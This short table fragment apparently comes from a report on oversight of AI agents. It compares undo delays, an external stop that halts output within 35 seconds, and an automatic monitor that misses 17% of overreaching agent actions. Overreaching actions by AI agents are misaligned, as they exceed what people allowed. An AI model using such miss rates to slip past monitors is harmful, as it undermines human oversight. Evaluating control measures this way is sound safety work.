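| Delays and undo | The time available | A longer window, if someone notices the error | Strong in principle, but the gain in practice is unmeasured here |
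| Stop outside the chat | Making the stop take effect | Output halts within 35 seconds of a decision | The company's figure for its own research jobs |
| Auto mode | Every step, without a person | 17% of overreaching actions missed and 0.4% of ordinary ones blocked | Limited: 52 harmful actions in the company's own test |
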